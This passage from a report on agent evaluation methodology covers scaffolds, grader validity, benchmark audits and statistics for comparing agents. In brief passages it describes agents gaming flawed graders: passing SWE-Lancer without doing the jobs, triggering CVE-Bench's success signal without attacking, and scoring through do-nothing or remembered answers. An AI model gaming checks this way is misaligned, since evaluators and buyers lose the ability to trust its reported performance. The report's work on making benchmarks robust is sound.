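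More recent evidence on programming suggests a smaller scaffold effect. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between models explained 2.7% of the variation in which runs succeeded, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. (The tasks themselves explained 32%.)

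Part of the reason is that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for their scores to vary. The weakest model had the largest gap between scaffolds. Token use still varied widely, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. On a benchmark with a little more room for improvement, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 83.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 80.5% in Terminus 2. Each figure has a margin of 2.3 points, so the ranges overlap.

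Evidence is much more limited for customer service, the work the refund firm cares about. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on the retail set of τ-bench by up to 0.267. That is a difference of four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, and the paper estimates the noise from a single attempt at about two tasks.

### One scaffold for all, or the best one for each

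Evaluators comparing models have to choose between giving them all the same scaffold and giving each the one that suits it best. A common scaffold, which Zhu and colleagues compare to a wind tunnel, can handicap a model that works badly with it, making the comparison unfair even though the setup is identical. Tuning the scaffold for each model gives a better measure of what that model can do, but makes a gap between two scores harder to explain.

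The international network's guide recommends always grading every model by the same criteria and with the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in grading. Its advice on how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a test of what a model is capable of will reveal little if the prompt doesn't suit that model.

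HAL began with common scaffolds, on the assumption that a good scaffold would serve most models about equally well. In December 2025 the team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that this assumption might have broken down. These are the scores of four Anthropic models in HAL's CORE-Agent scaffold and in Claude Code, before any corrections to the grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
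|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. Its drop of four tasks out of 45 could be chance, but the 36-point rise of Opus 4.5 could not. Opus 4.5 became the best-known case of a score that was too low when its result rose from 42% to 95%. The new scaffold raised it to 78%, and repairs to the grading raised it the rest of the way. Claude Code was also cheaper, since the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists the cost of a full evaluation of Opus 4.5 as $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code. The same page labels the CORE-Agent scores of the two Sonnet models as high reasoning effort but not their Claude Code scores, so their effort setting may have changed along with the scaffold.

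The HAL team doesn't know why the gap was so wide. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, any fixed scaffold will increasingly underestimate newer models' abilities, and a chart based on its results will show less progress than the models have made.

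### How weak elicitation hides ability

Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. When it is poor, an agent fails for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. It may misread an ambiguous instruction, or run out of tokens just before finishing. AssistantBench, one of HAL's web benchmarks, includes an instruction not to guess. Opus 4.1 followed it so strictly that it sometimes withheld an answer after finding the right information, and was scored as if it had not found it.

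Such underestimates can be large even in well-known tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper notes that differences of two to four points between models routinely count as progress.

A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If the grading is sound, a success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure proves only that this set-up did not. A different prompt or a longer time limit might have changed the outcome. This matters most when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a poor scaffold can make a capable model look safe.

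Tuning can also push a score too high if it uses the test cases themselves. To prevent this, the network's guide recommends three separate sets of tasks:

- two to five tasks for early experiments
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning
- the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

If the refund firm applied these percentages to 50 requests, only 10 to 15 would remain for the final score, far too few to detect a rare but costly error. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. With 1,000 requests on file, the firm can use larger sets. It should also record how much tuning each agent received. If a tester spends a month tuning one agent and an afternoon tuning another, their scores will partly reflect that difference.

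The firm wants to know how each product will perform in its own business, so it should run each agent in the supplier's scaffold, with the settings and spending limits it would use every day. It should give every agent the same requests and grade them all the same way. A special prompt that raises an agent's score is useful only if the firm plans to keep using that prompt.

### What general-purpose agents can do

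Many buyers would rather have one agent for refunds, technical support and office work than a specialised agent for each. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* tests this idea by running five general-purpose scaffolds with five models on six existing benchmarks that cover programming, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. No scaffold was tuned for a particular benchmark. A common protocol describes each task, its background information and the permitted actions in the same form, so every scaffold can attempt every benchmark.

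Four of the top five entries use Opus 4.5. They average success rates of 73%, 67%, 66% and 62%, and cost between $3.78 and $8.54 per task. The best of them uses a scaffold built with OpenAI's software and beats Claude Code by six points, so a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own scaffold. The remaining entry pairs Gemini 3 Pro with the same scaffold as the 62% entry and also reaches 62%, for $0.66 per task. That scaffold first shortens the list of tools the model has to consider. Adding this step helped every model tested and made some failing combinations usable. Overall, the choice of model still mattered more than the choice of scaffold.

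The leaderboard also reports that general agents match or beat the best specialised systems on most of the benchmarks. This does not necessarily contradict HAL, which kept the model the same. The leaderboard compares its own best result with the top entry on each benchmark's original leaderboard, and that entry may use an older model. A new model in a general scaffold can beat an old model in a specialised one even if specialisation still helps.

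Rodionov's experiments suggest that an agent's results depend on its scaffold as well as its model. With the same model, a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 outperformed the general agent, although it supplied no extra rules or solutions. Among other differences, the specialised scaffold controlled when to restart a game, while the general agent had to decide this itself. When Rodionov moved that decision to a short script, the general agent recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the gap, even though its instructions had already specified when to restart. This is an argument for enforcing a refund agent's most important rules in code, for instance by making the payment tool refuse any account that the customer hasn't verified.

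Failed runs on the Open Agent Leaderboard cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, because some agents keep working for a long time before giving up. A firm that estimates its bill from successful runs alone will set its budget too low.

### Memory, time and hardware

An agent that writes software also needs a computer to install packages and run tests. If the computer runs out of memory, the run can fail even when the agent's plan was right. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different allowances of computing resources, with everything else unchanged. The model scored six points higher with no limit than with the tightest allowance.

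Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. At first, Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded its amount even for a moment, and 5.8% of runs failed from infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended amount cut those errors to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents began to succeed with methods that need a powerful machine.

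One task is to build a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay well within the memory limit. Both approaches can work under a generous limit, while a tight one favours models that use less memory. Either limit is reasonable, but they test different things.

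The effect depends on the task. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed for each task and the higher limit at which the run is stopped, and that the two be close enough to give about the same score. It also advises doubting any lead of under three points unless both set-ups are documented and match. The measurements cover mainly Anthropic's own models, so the three-point threshold may not suit others. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has since loosened the limits on tasks where they were too tight for valid solutions to finish.

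Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0 and set an eight-hour limit for every task, which the leading models rarely reach. Limits can still affect a score. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. It sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the number of tokens it could write at once, and the organisers had not switched on a larger output limit that might have helped.

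A refund agent needs little memory, so the firm is more likely to have trouble with a slow order database or a busy model provider. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it did not measure this. The firm should run part of its test during its busiest hours.

The firm must also decide when an old result is no longer valid, since suppliers update their products. Terminal-Bench's version numbers offer a simple rule. If the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources change, the evaluator runs the agents again. If only the grader changes, the evaluator regrades the saved results, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid. By that rule, a supplier that replaces the model behind its refund agent has delivered a new system, and the firm has to repeat the test before the agent continues paying refunds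 on its own.

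## Building tasks and graders that measure the right thing

Having chosen which agents to test and how to set them up, the refund firm now has to turn its old requests into tasks, each with instructions, a working copy of the order system and a grader. A task has task validity when an agent can solve it if, and only if, the agent has the ability under test. If somebody has deleted the order behind a request, no agent can settle it, so the task is invalid however good its grader is. The grader also needs outcome validity, meaning that its verdict matches what the agent did. Even on a valid task, a grader that never checks which account received the money lacks outcome validity, because it can pass an agent that refunded the wrong account.

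Faults like these can survive careful review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had checked in several rounds. The instructions for one task named a heart-signal file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used a different file, so an agent that followed the instructions would get the wrong numbers. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, but its grader searched the list for the drugs' ordinary names. The benchmark's creators confirmed both faults and ten others.

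Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a task focus on their own solution and stop noticing what they have left unstated. If so, someone else should check the task.

### Checking the tasks

The fullest published guide to this work is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based it on 17 benchmarks popular with leading AI companies, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. It has ten checks for tasks, twenty for graders, and thirteen for reporting results.

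Three of the task checks concern tools. The evaluator should state the version of each tool, make sure outside services stay available and don't block the agent for sending too many requests, and stop the evaluation if a service goes down. Otherwise an outage counts as a failure by the agent. WebArena failed two of these checks because it depends on an outside service and did not handle interruptions properly.

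The evaluator should also clear the environment of everything left over from the previous run, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and freeze the environment so that it stays the same for everyone. BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, does not reset its databases between runs, so one agent's changes could spoil the next agent's attempt. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not isolate its tests from the agent, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

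The last four checks cover the implementation. The evaluator should verify the answer key and confirm that each task has a solution. They should write an oracle solver, a program that completes every task correctly, because a task is broken if the oracle's solution doesn't pass. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs. If capable agents always fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

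Errors in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, show why the answer key needs its own check. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reviewed 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and corrected 48. In 41 of them, the reference query was wrong. *SALUS* (2026) compares a revised set, which BIRD's maintainers published in November 2025, with an earlier one. In 109 tasks, the question was unchanged but the new reference query gave a different result, and manual checks found that the old answer was wrong every time.

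### Checking the graders

The right checks for a grader depend on how it works. The simplest kind compares the agent's text with an expected answer. If the comparison is exact, it has to allow for equivalent answers or it will reject correct ones, as CORE-Bench's grader did with "96.12". A looser grader, which only looks for the expected answer somewhere in the text, rejects fewer correct answers but may accept wrong ones. If the expected answer is $54.04, it would pass both "your refund is not $54.04" and a message that lists every possible sum.

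A model judge is a language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it succeeded. It can handle varied wording but makes its own mistakes. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive eight, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. The checklist calls for evidence that a judge is accurate, gives the same verdict when run again, agrees with people, and resists text designed to manipulate it.

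Evidence from customer transactions is more worrying for the refund firm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines model judges that monitor agents handling multi-step transactions for real customers. The judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

Most graders for agents that write software run the program and test what it does, but the tests can miss cases. One SWE-bench task asks the agent to repair a curve-fitting function that mishandles missing data. In the test, every row with missing data lacks both coordinates, so a faulty repair passed even though it stops with an error when only one coordinate is missing. The checklist recommends that people review the tests and that developers measure test quality, for example by the share of the code that the tests run.

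Some graders feed a program random inputs and compare its output with that of a correct version. The inputs must be able to expose mistakes. Suppose a function should replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers alone. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

τ-bench's comparison of final databases is an example of state matching. An evaluator using this method has to accept every correct final state, check that nothing else has changed, and make sure an agent is unlikely to reach the right state by accident. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, checks only the parts of the computer relevant to each task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

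It is hard to foresee every correct state, so a grader can fail an agent for finding a solution that serves the customer better than the one the benchmark's designers expected. Anthropic describes how Opus 4.5 found such a solution to a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of applicable checks each benchmark passed, based on the scores they published on the project's website.

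| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Graders | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| Cybench | Security exercises | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Research questions | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 100 | 50 | 31 |
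| BIRD | Database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena | Websites | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. These counts are less informative than the measured effects on scores, because a benchmark falls short if it misses a single check, and the checks differ in importance. MLE-bench fell short on task validity only because its instructions did not state the versions of tools such as Python. KernelBench missed every check for its graders.

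τ-bench has the best-known error. In 38% of its airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request, for instance because the ticket is non-refundable. The correct final database is then the same as the original one, and an agent that does nothing at all passes. This do-nothing agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%. In the retail set it passed only 6% of tasks. The problem has not gone away, since Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, warns that weak checks can give over 80% to an agent that hands in a blank template or an unedited file.

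KernelBench also overstated agents' performance, because its random inputs varied too little. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write more demanding tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on programs that the company Sakana AI had generated. They report that the original grading overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), one of the researchers, says instead that 31% of the programs that passed were wrong. The two figures agree only if almost all the programs had passed, so 31 points may be somewhat too high.

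OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated agents. Some of its tasks use live websites, and by the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. That is the largest loss that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

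### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader checked the database log for signs of an attempt but didn't check whether the attack had worked. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers found the fault by applying the checklist's requirement that the final state should reflect real success.

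The researchers found another fault through trial runs, in which agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often. Agents could trigger the success signal without carrying out the attack. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers fixed this. They report that overestimation fell by 33 points overall, which is about what the first repair achieved alone. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The case is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the checklist themselves and knew the benchmark well, so other teams may find fewer faults.

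### How grader errors can reverse a ranking

A faulty grader can change some agents' scores more than others, which can alter their ranking. This happens because agents fail in different ways, and a grader may catch some kinds of failure much more often than others.

Suppose the refund firm's grader compares the final databases and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outcomes, whichever agent produced them. Agent A handles 80% of requests correctly. When it fails, it usually pays the wrong sum, which shows up in the database, so only 10% of its failures pass. Agent B handles 75% correctly. When it fails, it typically pays the right sum without verifying the customer's identity. The database doesn't show that the check was skipped, so 60% of its failures pass.

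If s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that the grader passes, and b is the share of failures that it passes, then:

score = a × s + b × (1 − s)

Agent A: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.78

Agent B: 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

The worse agent leads by eight points. Its failures are also more dangerous, because a fraudster could exploit them. Running more tasks would only make the wrong scores more precise.

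If the firm knows a and b, it can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of runs, estimating the grader's error rates from that sample, and correcting the score. The correction goes back to a 1978 method for imperfect tests:

s = (score − b) ÷ (a − b)

This restores the correct order, giving agent A (0.78 − 0.10) ÷ 0.85, or 80%, and agent B, using the unrounded score, (0.8625 − 0.60) ÷ 0.35, or 75%.

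The correction works only if the judge's error rates come from runs of the agent being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them for another model assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both. If the firm labelled only agent A's runs and applied the resulting error rates to agent B, it would calculate a success rate of about 90% for B, which is even further from the truth than the raw score.

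The correction also becomes unstable when a and b are close together, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. For agent B, a one-point error in the score becomes nearly three points in the corrected figure. The estimate of b is also unreliable, since 50 hand-checked runs of agent B would contain only about 12 failures. And if a judge reports no defects, as happened with the batch that had 23 confirmed defects, the formula cannot recover any of them. The firm would do better to make its grader check that the agent verified the customer's identity.

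### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to produce a clean benchmark. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI dropped the set in February 2026 because of contamination and because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests.

The 138 problems that OpenAI audited were ones that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The 59.4% with material flaws break down as follows, in shares of all 138:

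- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had not asked for. One task described a single mathematical error, but its tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The other problems may also have faults, especially overly lenient tests, which a search among failures is unlikely to find. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that wrong solutions could pass on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting this changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

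Contamination made the problem of faulty tests worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting, edit_only, that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting in training, from the software's release notes. When tests reject every reasonable solution except the original, a model that has seen the original has an advantage.

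Others still use the benchmark, but with a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" and reports results on the 484 tasks that run properly on Epoch AI's own system.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

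The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. The models could have passed these because the tests were lenient, or by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

### What careful checking costs

The 2024 review of SWE-bench took about 5,100 individual expert assessments and still left dozens of faulty problems. Few benchmark developers have the resources for a review that large, and a firm with one refund agent certainly doesn't.

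AI models have made it much cheaper to find some faults in evaluation tasks. Tu and colleagues used five models to look for contradictions in the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings of each of 50 bioinformatics tasks. The audit cost under $15 and took less than 12 minutes. Experts had separately identified 24 faults in these tasks. The models together found 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. All five models also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, a problem the experts had not recorded as a fault.

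The models produced 383 findings, many of them repeats or minor points, and people still had to decide which were real. In a follow-up, sorting the 272 findings that did not match an expert correction took less than an hour, which most teams can spare, and left five possible problems worth pursuing. But Tu and colleagues designed the method for tasks with a definite output, and they leave interactive tool use, such as a refund conversation, for future work.

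Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar approach on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their AI auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. When people checked 56 of the major faults it reported, they found 73% of the reports entirely right and 91% at least partly right, so the auditor raises some false alarms. It also misses some faults, having found 14 of 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed to fix. The 25.7% is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but the auditor isn't accurate enough to justify deleting tasks without further checks.

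Removing the tasks the auditor had flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would also rise somewhat if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones, so a better test is to repair the tasks and run the agents again. Terminal-Bench (2026) did this for version 2.1, correcting 28 tasks, including one that specified a query in one database language but tested for another. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and every task in the new version has now been solved. Many of the corrections came from users, and one AI company's work contributed to 11 of the 28, so a public channel for reporting faults is an easy and useful addition to any audit.

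### Where the checklist falls short

τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified both received full marks for task validity. Since then, OpenAI has found its 82 faulty problems, and the HAL team at Princeton has warned on *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the page for the 26 tasks that remain, lists what was wrong with the others. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, and some tasks asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

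The score sheets help explain how the checklist missed this. τ-bench received its points for a correct answer key and solvable tasks because its paper described a manual check of both. SWE-bench Verified received them because its solutions came from real software projects, where expert developers had reviewed them. An auditor who works this way learns that somebody checked the tasks, which is weaker evidence than rechecking a sample would provide.

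The scoring also involves judgement. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as their main example of poor task validity, but their score sheet counts it against τ-bench's grader. WebArena lost a point for implementation flaws, although the stated reason is that the researchers found none. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may be incomplete because it is based on benchmarks in use between January 2024 and March 2025. They also acknowledge that later versions of those benchmarks may score differently. τ-bench's maintainers, for example, released corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated.

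The checklist is most useful as a list of experiments, and a few are easy enough for the refund firm to run before it tests a real agent. An employee who did not write the tasks can try to complete them using only the information the agent will have. A script that carries out the agreed solution to each request should score 100%. A script that pays the right sum to the wrong account should score zero on every request that calls for a payment.

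The firm should also run an agent that does nothing. The firm's test has ten requests from each of five groups, and if policy requires the agent to refuse all ten late returns, the do-nothing agent will pass 20% of the tasks. The firm can prevent this by requiring the agent to look up the order and give the customer the correct reason for the refusal. It should then read a sample of each agent's passing runs and failing runs, because agent B's unverified payments would appear only among the passes.

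## Repeating runs and working out the uncertainty

The refund firm now has 50 tasks it trusts, and an agent completes 40 of them. If the firm repeated the test, the agent might complete 37 or 43, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. If the firm had taken 50 other requests from its files, the score would probably have changed too, because some requests are harder than others. Both kinds of luck affect the 80% score, and with only one run per task, the firm can't tell how much each contributed.

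*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How identical runs come apart

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A three-point improvement reported from a single run might therefore be due to chance.

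In one task, the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

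Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output the same every time. In practice, small rounding errors vary with how the hardware divides up the work, and they can change which token the model picks. Scores at temperature zero varied at least as much as scores at the usual settings. Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, scored 31.4% in one scaffold at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to make results steadier, partly because it alters the model's behaviour.

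### The margin around 80%

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the value it estimates. For n tasks with one run each and a success rate of p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, this gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 69% to 91%. The agent could be failing on anywhere from one request in eleven to nearly one in three.

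This interval uses a normal approximation that works well only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For 40 successes out of 50, the choice of method makes little difference, since the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 67% to 89%. It matters much more for very high scores. If the agent passed all 50 tasks, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%, so the agent could still fail on up to 7% of requests.

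Repeating each task reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the two parts, which can be written as:

(standard error)² = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ n

B is the variance in the agent's chance of success across tasks. W is the variance in results across repeated runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. K is the number of runs per task. For pass-or-fail tasks, B and W add up to p × (1 − p), so the standard error with one run per task is 5.7 points however the total is divided between them.

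The split determines how much the firm gains from repeating its runs. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. The steady agent's variance is all between tasks, so five runs per task leave the standard error at 5.7 points. The erratic agent's variance is all within tasks, so five runs per task reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

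A common mistake is to treat five runs of 50 tasks as 250 separate tasks. This gives an uncertainty of 2.5 points for both agents, which is right for the erratic one but far too low for the steady one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains both this mistaken formula and a correct one.

The same paper measured the split for real agents by running each question in GAIA, the web-research benchmark, 64 times. On the hardest questions, chance differences between runs of the same question made up 70% of the variance for an agent based on GPT-4o and 37% for one based on GPT-5. On the easier questions, they made up about a quarter for the GPT-5 agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar share, 22%, for Anthropic's Sonnet on a set of 87 tasks.

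These results suggest that a firm with 1,000 past requests and a limited budget should test more of them before repeating any of them many times. If it can afford 400 runs, trying 100 requests four times each gives a more precise overall score than trying ten requests 40 times each. In an example where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that the first plan makes the standard error 68% smaller than the second does. The firm still needs a few repeats to tell a steady agent from an erratic one.

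### Telling two agents apart

Suppose a second agent seems to be five points better than the first. Before testing them, the firm can work out how many tasks it would need to confirm a difference of that size. If it tests the two agents on different tasks, it needs this many for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of first agent + variance of second agent) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of size d, at 80%. The variance for each agent is p × (1 − p). Comparing 80% with 85% takes about 900 tasks per agent, and comparing 80% with 75% takes about 1,090, so 1,000 is a reasonable working figure. With 50 tasks per agent, the firm could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 20 points.

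Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That number suits a developer who is still fixing obvious faults, but it is too small for a buyer choosing between two finished products.

The firm needs fewer tasks if it gives both agents the same ones. A very hard task then lowers both scores and doesn't change the difference between them. Only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails provide evidence about which agent is better. Suppose that the second agent alone solves 10% of the tasks, the first alone solves 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the remaining 85%. The variance of the per-task difference is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and the firm needs about 460 tasks instead of 900. If the agents' successes were unrelated, using the same tasks would not reduce the number needed.

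*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that matching two models' results problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if each runs once per problem and the comparison ignores which problems each solved. Matching the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

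Repeated runs help more when comparing two similar models than when scoring a single agent. Similar models tend to find the same tasks hard, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between tasks. The remaining variation comes mostly from chance differences between runs of the same task, which repeated runs reduce. When Wang compared two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from these chance differences was about six times that from the choice of tasks.

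Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a two-point difference, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These run counts apply only to comparing agents on the benchmark's 500 tasks. In Wang's example, one model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly, and another always answers 52. Repeating the test will give a two-point gap every time, but another set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

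Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example contains an arithmetic slip, and with the variances it assumes, the answer should be about 730. That is still far more than many agent benchmarks contain, including Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks.

### pass@k and pass^k

The steady agent and the erratic agent both score 80%, but two measures based on repeated runs distinguish them. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. The second, pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k runs succeed.

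| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵. Evaluators don't know an agent's true chance on each task, so they estimate the measures from m runs, of which c succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

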